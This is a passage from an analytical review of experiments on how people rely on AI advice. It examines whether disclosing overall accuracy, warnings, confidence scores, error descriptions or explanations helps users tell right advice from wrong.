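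The task made it unusually easy to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Students knew the rule and could see the cells, so anyone who doubted the AI could look again and find the right answer, whereas a loan officer who doubts a recommendation has no such rule to apply. The students also needed almost no help, so the AI could do little to improve their answers but could still mislead them.

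After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had read nothing came closest to the true 17%, with an average estimate of 22%, yet it followed more of the AI's wrong advice than any other group. These students may have formed their impression of the error rate too late for it to stop them from accepting errors.

In a second experiment, with 198 people, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". Participants who read the warning followed about 17% of the wrong advice, while those who did not read it followed about 30%. The warning again made hardly any difference when the advice was right.

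The benefit nearly vanished in a repeat of the experiment with 243 people. Participants who were given the warning followed 32% of the wrong advice, and those who weren't followed 35%, which is not a significant difference. A third group worked without the AI and made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

After the AI was turned off, error rates on this kind of sample were 15% among people who had seen the earlier warning, 24% among those who had used the AI without a warning, and 6% among those who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's mistakes into their later decisions, because only the group without a warning differed significantly from those who had worked alone. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether the warning protected people even on this kind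 of sample.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

A warning does harm if it also makes people reject correct advice. The Deusto experiment could hardly detect that harm, because participants could find the right answers for the tissue samples without the AI. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment from Paderborn University with harder tasks. In it, 131 people sorted images in two sessions, first alone and then with a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online.

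All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition is useful for spotting the others, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Neither group saw a percentage. The AI was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%.

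Participants needed the AI's help. Their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they told the two kinds of image apart, averaged 0.95 alone and 1.83 with the AI. These scores correspond to about 68% and 82% correct for someone who favours neither answer.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice followed | 46.0% | 44.2% |
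| Change in d′ when advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Change in d′ when advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Change in d′ overall | +0.89 | +0.85 |

People who read the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and this difference was probably real. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but chance could easily explain that. Overall, they improved a little less. The paper's abstract describes this as worse performance. Its discussion describes it as no change with "a small tendency" to worsen, which fits the numbers better. The instruction helped in only one of the four versions, the shapes task in the laboratory.

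A likely reason the results differ from those for the students' tissue samples is that scepticism helps people who can check the advice. The Paderborn participants often could not check it, and a person who doubts an AI without knowing where it errs will reject some of its right answers. Peters and Scharlau see a parallel with chatbot disclaimers, which also warn users to be careful without specifying where.

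The participants also learned through use that the AI was worse than promised. Their reported trust did not fall after its accuracy first dropped to 75%, but it did after accuracy had dropped to 60% and then 45%. When the good advice returned, their performance recovered to its level before the drop, but their trust did not recover.

### Choosing among AI systems

In all these experiments, people had one AI and decided whether to take its advice. A disappointing figure can be more useful to someone who can choose another system. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people that choice in *When Life Gives You AI*. In each of 30 rounds, participants diagnosed a skin image, decided on a loan or judged whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they learned after each round whether the answer was right. Good systems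 were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy label. Good systems were always labelled about 90%. Two thirds of the bad ones were labelled about 65%, but the other third were also labelled about 90%, because they did well in tests but failed on new cases. A low label therefore always identified a bad system, but a system with a high label could be good or bad.

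The researchers assumed that people working alone would get about 55% right. The accuracy that a participant could expect from handing over a decision follows from the design:

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking any system | Picking one labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six bad systems, the labels make handing decisions over a good choice when it would otherwise be a mistake. With nine bad systems, three of the four systems labelled 90% are bad, so a participant would do better deciding alone.

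People used the labels to avoid bad systems, and their results improved substantially when three or six systems were bad. The benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling of the number of bad systems. It was smaller when nine were bad, and participants also became worse at interpreting the labels. The labels improved people's choice of system but did not change how often they handed over decisions, the reverse of what happened in the fake-review experiment.

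This is good evidence that accuracy figures help people compare systems. It does not show that the figures help people spot a good system's mistakes, because participants who let a system decide could not review its answer before it counted.

Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people a second label, for the quality of the data behind each system. Together, the two labels let participants identify every good system with certainty. They avoided the nine bad systems they faced, but they handed only about 58% of their decisions to the system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on it too little because they disliked risk. Participants may also have been overconfident, like the game-show participants who were told that their adviser was right on three transcripts out of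 five and still preferred their own answers.

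## Why does a disclosed figure sometimes change nothing?

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, telling people the AI's accuracy made no detectable difference to their decisions. The 281 participants finished with these scores:

| What participants saw | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| The recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| The same, with a comparison to something familiar | 102 | 48% |

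The one-point difference between the first two groups was not significant (p = 0.345). Agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR also did not differ significantly among the three groups. Still, 84% of participants changed at least one decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, so they did not simply ignore it.

They also had plenty of room to improve. According to the paper's results section, the AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. (The paper's account of how the researchers chose the applications implies six, but only seven fits the agreement rates of about 70% that it reports.)

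Participants' errors were split almost equally between following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. The AI gave seven right recommendations and three wrong ones, so participants followed about 65% of the right advice and 79% of the wrong advice. They probably followed a larger share of the wrong advice because the task was so hard that they would often have made the same mistakes without the AI.

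Participants may have misunderstood the percentage, distrusted the system or thought they could do better alone. Or the figure may have affected them, but too little for the experiment to detect.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

Given the group sizes and the variation in individual scores, disclosing the figure could plausibly have lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by as much as three points or raised it by as much as five. A large improvement is therefore unlikely.

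A change in reliance is harder to rule out from accuracy scores alone. When an AI is right 70% of the time, following a random extra 10% of its recommendations raises accuracy by only four points. The scores would therefore be compatible with a rise in agreement of up to about 13 points.

He and colleagues also compared agreement directly, which is a better test, but did not report each group's average. In a similar experiment with 249 people, individual agreement rates had a standard deviation of 17 points. If the loan participants varied as much, the margin of error for the difference between the first two groups would be about five points. The experiment would then probably have detected an increase as large as the 15-point one in Lai and Tan's fake-review study, but it could have missed an increase of three or four points.

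For the loan experiment, the researchers planned a sample that would have a 90% chance of detecting a "moderate" effect, one that explains about 6% of the variation between people. In the speed-dating study, stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement. By a rough calculation, the loan experiment had about a one in three chance of missing an effect that small.

The loan study also tested only one accuracy figure, 75%. He and colleagues avoided 90% and 95% because people might follow such an AI just to be nearly certain of the bonus. But those figures increased reliance in the speed-dating study, while 60% and 70% made little difference. If the loan participants already expected the AI to be right about three times in four, the disclosure gave them no new information. The researchers did not ask what accuracy participants expected. They suggest that participants may have stopped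 noticing a sentence that was the same for every application.

### Do people misunderstand the percentage?

He and colleagues asked participants to rate how good they were with numbers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then compared the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter:

| | High numeracy | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Switch rate (disagreements only) | 39% | 44% | 41% |
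| RAIR | 35% | 41% | 39% |
| RSR | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Final accuracy | 50% | 52% | 55% |

None of these differences was significant, and the people who rated themselves worst with numbers scored slightly better than the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that poor numeracy kept people from using the figure.

However, the table combines people who saw the figure with people who did not. A direct test would compare the figure's effect on people with high and low numeracy. Self-ratings of numeracy may also measure confidence as much as skill. When Suresh and colleagues gave people mathematics questions, those who did well seemed to make better use of information about an AI.

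The comparisons with familiar things tested more directly whether participants had struggled with the bare percentage. Participants in that group read that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French trains. They made significantly fewer right decisions than either of the other groups, although the comparisons should have helped if the bare percentage had been the problem.

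He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the system could be wrong, so they relied on it less. This explanation does not fit the numbers very well. If people had simply followed less advice at random, agreement would have had to fall by about 15 points to lower accuracy by six. A fall that large should have been visible, but agreement was not significantly lower. Participants may have become worse at choosing which advice to follow, or the group's own initial answers may have been worse by chance.

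Many participants did not feel they needed a comparison to understand the accuracy figure. Of the 102 who saw one, 57 commented on it negatively and 32 positively. Fourteen of the critics said the percentage was clear enough by itself, and another fourteen were unfamiliar with the thing it was compared with. One participant found it ironic to illustrate 75% accuracy with weather forecasts, which they thought were usually wrong.

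He and colleagues ran a second study with 248 new participants to check whether the choice of comparison mattered. Each person saw all three comparisons, with four applications for each, and the AI was right on three of every four. Participants rated their familiarity with French train punctuality at 1.7 out of 6 and with weather forecasts at 5.1, yet they relied on the AI about equally with either comparison.

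In the second study, a more familiar comparison worked no better than an unfamiliar one. Everyone saw both the percentage and a comparison, so the study cannot show whether either comparison worked better than the percentage alone. He et al. still take this result as confirmation that such comparisons do not produce appropriate reliance.

### Do people give the percentage the wrong weight?

Someone can know perfectly well what 75% means and still give it too little weight. *Human Misunderstanding of Stated AI Accuracy* reports two experiments, with 91 and 20 participants, in which people undervalued high accuracy figures and overvalued low ones. The paper describes this pattern with a curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options:

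w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w* is the weight that people give it. The number γ (gamma) sets the amount of distortion: at 1 there is none, and lower values bend the curve more. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use 0.71, a value fitted to survey answers from the United States. For an AI that is 75% accurate, this gives:

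w(0.75) = 0.815 ÷ (0.815 + 0.374)^1.41 ≈ 0.64

People would treat a 75%-accurate AI as if it were right 64% of the time. A loan officer who is 70% sure of a decision would therefore keep their own answer when they should switch to the AI's. Below about 40%, the distortion reverses, and people would treat a stated 20% as about 25%.

This could explain why people rely too little on a good AI, but only if they distort the AI's percentage more than their own confidence. The curve always gives a higher probability a higher weight. If the officer applied the same curve to their own 70% and the AI's 75%, the AI's figure would still get the higher weight, and the officer would switch.

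The curve also fails to explain some of the stranger results. It gives a stated 50% a weight of 46%, so it cannot be why "50%" raised reliance in the fake-review study. And it cannot explain why some people in the game-show study followed an adviser they knew was right only 20% of the time, since they would have done better to guess even if they had treated that 20% as 25%.

The small samples are another reason for caution. If a study measures what share of 20 people do something, chance alone can move the result by about 22 percentage points either way. With 91 people, the margin is still about 10 points.

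Nizri and colleagues tried to correct for the curve. They asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve a loan. A model gave a separate probability for each case. One group saw probabilities adjusted to cancel the expected distortion, so that a probability of 79% would appear as roughly 90%.

People's decisions followed the adjusted probabilities more closely than the unadjusted ones, although they did not report trusting the model more. This is consistent with the curve, but the adjustment also moves the numbers towards 0% and 100%, and people may act more decisively on extreme numbers even if they don't misjudge probabilities. People who follow a model more closely also don't necessarily make better decisions. Adjusting an overall accuracy figure in this way would be dishonest, because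 a developer would have to label a 79%-accurate system as 90% accurate.

### Do people distrust the system?

After the loan task, participants filled in a questionnaire about the system's competence, how well they understood it, its developers' intentions and their trust in it. The three groups gave almost the same answers, and group membership explained practically none of the variation in trust (p = 0.979). The figure therefore seems to have changed people's attitude to the AI as little as it changed their behaviour.

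Participants' general attitude to automation mattered more. He and colleagues also measured how inclined people were to trust automated systems of any kind, and correlated this with their reliance. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.)

| Measure | Correlation with inclination to trust automation |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.28 |
| Switch rate | 0.27 |
| RAIR | 0.27 |
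| RSR | −0.18 |
| Final accuracy | 0.20 |

In this experiment, people who trusted automation more accepted more of the AI's right advice, but also more of its wrong advice. They still made more right decisions overall, because the AI was right more often than they were. On the sceptical view of accuracy disclosures, a figure that did raise trust would likewise increase reliance on both right and wrong advice.

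The correlations are weak, however, and trust explains only about 7% of the variation in RAIR. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so using the AI may have affected their answers. In the second loan study, people who trusted automation more again agreed with the AI more often, but the correlations with RAIR and RSR were close to zero and not significant.

Distrust may therefore partly explain why some people rely on AI less than others, but it does not explain why the figure had no effect. To show that distrust was the reason, researchers would have to find that the figure influenced only people who trusted automation. He and colleagues do not report that comparison.

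### Do people overrate themselves?

He and colleagues favor the explanation that participants overestimated their ability to judge loans, which disclosing the AI's accuracy does not correct.

Suppose a loan officer feels 95% sure of easy decisions and 80% sure of hard ones, but gets only 70% and 45% of them right. The AI's disclosed accuracy of 75% is lower than both of the officer's estimates, so the officer keeps all of their own answers. If the AI is equally accurate on easy and hard applications, it would have done better than the officer on both.

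He and colleagues did not ask the loan participants how well they thought they were doing, so the evidence for their explanation comes from other studies. The game-show participants, for example, were clearly overconfident.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a similar result. Its 27 participants, who knew that the AI was about 76% accurate, got 37.0% of a set of visual puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Yet they had rated their confidence in their first answers at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and the more confident they were, the less often they switched. Everyone saw the accuracy figure, so the experiment cannot show whether it had any effect, but people evidently still followed the AI less often than they should have.

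People have some sense of their own ability. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants with more confidence in themselves tended to be more accurate, whether or not they had received advice. But confidence can rise and fall with accuracy and still be too high throughout, as it is for the loan officer above. To compare themselves with a stated percentage, people need their confidence to match their actual accuracy.

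The experiment that bears most directly on this is by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 people multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning, with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers then grouped them by whether that estimate was too low, correct or too high:

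| | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch rate (disagreements only) | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated themselves followed the AI less and did worse. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Of the 63 lowest scorers, 46 overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers.

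Ignoring the AI could also be the cause of overestimation rather than its result. Two people might both guess that they got four answers right, when one followed the AI and did get four, and the other ignored it and got two. The second person counts as overestimating only because ignoring the AI lowered their score. The researchers asked for the estimates after people had used the advice, so they could not separate poor self-knowledge from the results of poor reliance.

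RSR, which measures how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, is another reason for doubt. Overconfident people should score well on it, but those who overestimated themselves scored worst. They seem to have handled advice badly both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which overconfidence alone would not explain.

### Does it help to show people their own mistakes?

If overconfidence is the obstacle, correcting it should improve reliance. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave about half of their participants a short tutorial between two sets of six questions. The tutorial had four practice questions, and participants whose final answer to one was wrong saw the right answer and an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong.

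The tutorial was followed by more realistic self-assessments. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Their reliance changed as follows:

| | Overestimators (50) | Underestimators (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 60% → 57% | 68% → 70% |
| Switch rate (disagreements only) | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
| RAIR | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
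| RSR | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |

Neither group followed noticeably more or less advice than before. The overestimators appear to have become better at choosing which advice to follow, although none of their gains met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The underestimators became clearly worse at this. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial made these people overconfident, or that seeing the AI's mistakes put them off its advice.

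Luck may be a simpler explanation for much of both changes. With only six questions, some people score low through bad luck and others score high through good luck. Low scorers are more likely to have overestimated themselves, and high scorers to have underestimated themselves. The same luck is unlikely to recur on the next six questions, so the group that overestimated itself tends to improve and the group that underestimated itself tends to decline, with or without a tutorial. The two groups did end up close together, at 51% and 55%.

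The researchers compared people who took the tutorial with people who answered the same four questions without feedback. On the second set of questions, they found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or in any measure of reliance, again by their strict threshold. The evidence that correcting people's view of themselves improves their reliance is therefore weak, at least in this experiment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites more positive evidence from Ma and colleagues, who found that people with more realistic confidence in themselves relied on AI more rationally and got better results with it.

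The content of the feedback may matter too. The AI was wrong on two of the four practice questions, so the tutorial made it look less accurate than it was, and the tutorial never showed people their own score alongside the AI's. The speed-dating participants saw both scores and then agreed with the model more often. Every group received that feedback, though, so practice may have contributed to the increase.

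## Do more specific disclosures help users tell right advice from wrong?

A more specific disclosure varies with the type of answer, the kind of case or the individual case, so unlike an overall accuracy figure, it can give users a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. If it works, the gap between how often users follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice should widen.

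### Error rates for each type of answer

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss something real, so there are several ways to describe its accuracy. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three:

- the overall success rate, or overall accuracy
- the hit rate and correct rejection rate, which are the share of real threats that set off the alarm and the share of harmless cases that do not
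- the predictive values, here the share of alarms and the share of silences that are right.

Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automatic detector looked for people in photographs from simulated drones. The students could not see the joystick task and the photographs at the same time. When the detector raised an alarm, they could accept it or leave the joystick task to check the photographs themselves.

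Students who knew the detector's predictive values or overall success rate relied on it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who knew its hit and correct rejection rates. The hit rate is the chance of an alarm if there is a threat. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is a threat, and that chance can be far lower than the hit rate if threats are rare, as in the earlier disease-screening example.

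Du and colleagues had expected the predictive values to do best, since they are specific and directly usable. They concluded instead that the overall rate did comparably well, so a coarse figure that people can use directly may serve them about as well as a finer one. However, the experiment compared disclosures only with each other, not with no disclosure. The students could also check the photographs, so relying on the detector appropriately depended partly on checking at the right times.

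The earlier studies that Du and colleagues review had mixed results. In one by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), people searched simulated sonar returns for targets, with rings on the display showing how likely a target was. The rings did not seem to help people distinguish targets from noise.

Sonar was also the setting for Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They asked 70 people to find mines in images of the seafloor, sometimes with help from a system that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The system had two settings, and half of the images contained a mine in both:

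| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms (in 50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Share of boxes that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of images without a box that had no mine | 80% | 88% |

An "83% accurate" label would fit both settings, although with the second setting a box is slightly weaker evidence of a mine and the absence of a box is slightly stronger evidence that there is none. Half of the participants were told the false-alarm rate before using each setting. They trusted the system more than the others did and were about equally ready to report a mine with either setting. The other participants reported mines more readily with the setting that flagged mines more readily. Because mines were equally common throughout, it was more sensible to be equally ready with both settings,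 but the participants who knew the rate were not significantly more accurate. They were also no better at telling images with mines from images without.

The disclosure may have been too hard to use. The instructions said false alarms occurred in 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The rates across all trials were 6% and 12%, so anyone who took the wording literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were. Participants also had little to gain from the system. After some practice, they got 84% of the images right alone, compared with 81% to 82% with its help. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies disclose the predictive value instead.

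### Descriptions of where an AI fails

A developer who has tested an AI thoroughly may know which kinds of cases it handles badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling users about these cases helps. One of their examples is a warning that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

In one experiment, 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third worked alone. Another third had help from an AI and read that it was 90% accurate. The rest had the same help and read the same figure, but also read a description of the AI's accuracy on two kinds of item that it often got wrong. Ten of the 30 items each person judged were of those two kinds. Both groups with AI help knew its overall accuracy, so comparing them isolates the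 effect of the more specific disclosure.

Cabrera and colleagues found that the descriptions could significantly improve final accuracy because people corrected some of the AI's mistakes on items with a warning and tended to rely more on the AI for items without one.

The second effect makes sense because the absence of a warning is also informative. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time on a difficult tenth of the cases. It must then be right 95% of the time on the rest. Someone who knows which cases are difficult should trust the AI less on those, and more on the others, than someone who knows only the overall figure.

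The benefit was not universal and, according to Cabrera and colleagues, depended on how obvious the AI's mistakes already were and whether people could correct them. If the AI is usually wrong about a type of case, a user can choose the other answer when there are only two, but has to know which is right when there are several. The experiment may overstate the everyday benefit, because a third of its items came from the AI's weak areas, which real users would probably encounter less often.

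Cabrera and colleagues argue that warning users of a known weakness can make sense because removing it is often expensive and unreliable. Developers interviewed in an earlier study described fixing one failure only for the model to start failing in an unrelated way.

### From one overall figure to a figure for each case

An experiment from 2025 compared several levels of detail directly. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person made 40 judgments after ten practice ones and learned after each whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. One group worked without it, and the other four saw its prediction with different information:

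- nothing else
- a statement before they started that the AI was 80% accurate
- a confidence score for each prediction, which is the AI's own estimate that its answer is right
- the AI's accuracy on similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

To produce the accuracy figures for similar people, the researchers trained a second model to group people by how often the first model was wrong about them.

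Behzad and colleagues report their results on following advice as odds. Someone who follows 80% of the advice has odds of four to one, and doubling those odds to eight to one would mean following about 89%. The last two columns compare each group with the one that saw only the prediction, after adjusting for age and practice scores:

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice |
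|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | | |
| Prediction and "80%" | 79.6% | +32% | +33% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | +106% | −7% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | +123% | −18% |

The overall figure raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by almost the same proportion, though only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. We would expect similar increases if people read the figure as an endorsement. The two case-level figures more than doubled the odds of following right advice and did not significantly change the odds of following wrong advice, so people who saw them were better at choosing which advice to follow.

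The AI's eight mistakes show how this worked. The researchers selected the cases so that on half of the mistakes the case-level figures were low, as they should be, and on the other half they were misleadingly high:

| What participants saw | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and "80%" | +38% | +31% |
| Prediction and confidence | −39% | +179% |
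| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | −45% | +88% |

Participants who saw only "80%" could not tell these two kinds of mistake apart, and neither change in their behaviour was significant. Those who saw a figure for each case avoided more of the mistakes that came with low figures but accepted more of those that came with high ones. The benefit of such figures therefore depends on the share of an AI's mistakes that come with low figures. The researchers fixed that share at half in this experiment, so the benefit might be larger or smaller with another AI.

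According to the paper's abstract, telling people where the AI is strong or weak helps them calibrate their trust, and according to its discussion, this worked slightly better than confidence scores. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the AI's mistakes, and the confidence group's average score was a point higher. Unlike a loan officer, both groups also learned the right answer after every decision, so they could work out what a low figure meant.

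### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right. For example, about 90% of the answers that a calibrated AI gives with 90% confidence are right. This is different from the calibration of reliance, which is about how users behave.

Suppose three AI systems each answer the same 100 cases and get 80 right:

| System | First 60 cases | Other 40 cases |
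|---|---|---|
| Flat scores | 80% confident, 48 right | 80% confident, 32 right |
| Varied scores | 90% confident, 54 right | 65% confident, 26 right |
| Inflated scores | 99% confident, 54 right | 95% confident, 26 right |

The flat scores are perfectly calibrated but no more useful than an overall accuracy figure. The varied scores are also calibrated, and they separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. The inflated scores separate the answers equally well but are badly calibrated.

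Suppose a user would get 70% of either group of cases right alone. With the varied scores, this user does best by following the AI on the first 60 cases and keeping their own answers on the other 40, which gives 82 right answers on average. With the inflated scores, the AI always appears more reliable than the user, so a user who believes them will follow every answer and get 80 right. With feedback, they might eventually learn to be wary when this system reports "95%".

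To be useful, scores therefore have to be both calibrated and higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Psychologists call the second property metacognitive sensitivity.

### How people respond to confidence

People follow confident advice more often, whether or not it is right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found this in a 2026 experiment, reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, in which 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and then could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

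The paper gives the odds of two kinds of harmful reliance: giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer against right advice. Converted to approximate percentages, they are:

| | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer changed to right advice | about 65% | about 15% |
| Right first answer given up for wrong advice | about 30% | about 10% |

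High confidence made people far more likely to accept right advice, and also more likely to accept wrong advice. The advice helped more when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

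Fregosi and colleagues also scored appropriate reliance, including some cases where the person already agreed with the AI and rightly became more or less confident. The score was 0.47 on the first set of puzzles and 0.25 on the second. They conclude that AI systems need well-calibrated confidence.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison overstates what calibration can achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call confidence calibrated when it matches the result on that puzzle. No real AI could meet that standard throughout, because its confidence would have to be high on every correct answer and low on every wrong one. An AI that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.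 Everyone also saw confidence labels, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

An earlier experiment did include people who saw no confidence information. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers reported on 135 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each person had help from one of three image classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. About half of the participants saw only the classifier's best answer. The rest saw the possible answers shaded in green, darker where the classifier was more confident. All participants learned the right answer after each photograph.

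| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on odds of switching | Effect on odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate | +41% | No significant effect |
| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

These effects on accuracy are fairly small. If people would otherwise have been right 70% of the time, a 23% fall in the odds of being right would take them to about 64%. If they would have been right 80% of the time, a 14% rise in the odds would take them to about 82%.

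The result for the best classifier is good evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. If people choose at random when to switch to the answer of an AI more accurate than they are, switching less often should lower their accuracy. These participants switched less often and were right more often, so they were probably choosing better. With the worst classifier, participants switched more often and were right less often, which could happen without any change in how well they chose.

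Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the worst classifier's confidence misled people because it was the most poorly calibrated of the three. They could not test this, since the classifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration. The shading also showed participants the classifier's second and third choices, which could have prompted some of the extra switching. The statistical evidence may be weaker than it looks, because each person made 192 decisions and the analysis, as the paper describes it, adjusts for how distorted the photographs were but not for differences between people.

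### Why confidence scores can fail to help

Confidence scores made no detectable difference in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). In the study, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, and an automated aid advised them which way to turn. The aid was right 24 of the 32 times it recommended a turn, and half of the students saw its confidence each time.

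| | No confidence shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 51.3% | 60.6% |

The gap between how often students followed right and wrong advice was narrower among those who saw the scores, but that may be chance. Each student received only eight wrong recommendations, and the 9-point difference between the groups in how often they followed them has a margin of error of about 17 points. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a benefit, though it cannot rule one out.

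The scores themselves were a likely obstacle. They were lower for harder situations, as they should have been, but they varied much less than the aid's real accuracy:

| Situation | Number | Confidence shown | Aid's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 58% |

The aid was never wrong in the kind of situation where a student saw 78%, but it was wrong in five out of twelve situations of the kind where a student saw 67%. With figures that close, a student might reasonably have treated the two alike.

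Many students may also have already known what they could have learned from the scores. Across both groups, students followed the aid 81% of the time in easy situations, 73% in moderate ones and 64% in difficult ones. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from the feedback after each round that the aid was less reliable when the ships would pass close to each other. A confidence score based on the same visible feature adds little for someone who has noticed it.

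### Showing how the AI reached its advice

Pharmer and colleagues had more success with an explanation before the task. The rules of navigation generally require a ship to turn right in this situation. In a previous study with the same kind of aid, students often rejected its advice to turn left. The researchers then changed the aid so that it accounted for the rules, and told 72 new students that it did.

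| | Previous study | Aid considers the rules, and students know it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to turn followed | 66% | 72% |
| Advice to turn left followed | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong advice followed | 85% | 68% |

If the instructions caused these changes, they helped students tell right advice from wrong, because students followed more advice overall but less of the wrong advice. A student who knows that the aid accounted for the rule and still recommended turning left has a better reason to accept the exception.

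However, the researchers changed the aid and the instructions together, and they compared students from two separate studies instead of assigning them at random. The new aid's advice may have been easier to accept. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. The researchers are inconsistent about whether the ships ended up safer. They report an improvement when presenting the first experiment's results, but no improvement in the general discussion.

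In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants chose between two drones for a mission. An automated aid recommended one after adjusting for hazards such as thunderstorms. All participants saw the aid's final scores for each drone. On every decision, half also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from this display, so these participants could find the mistake.

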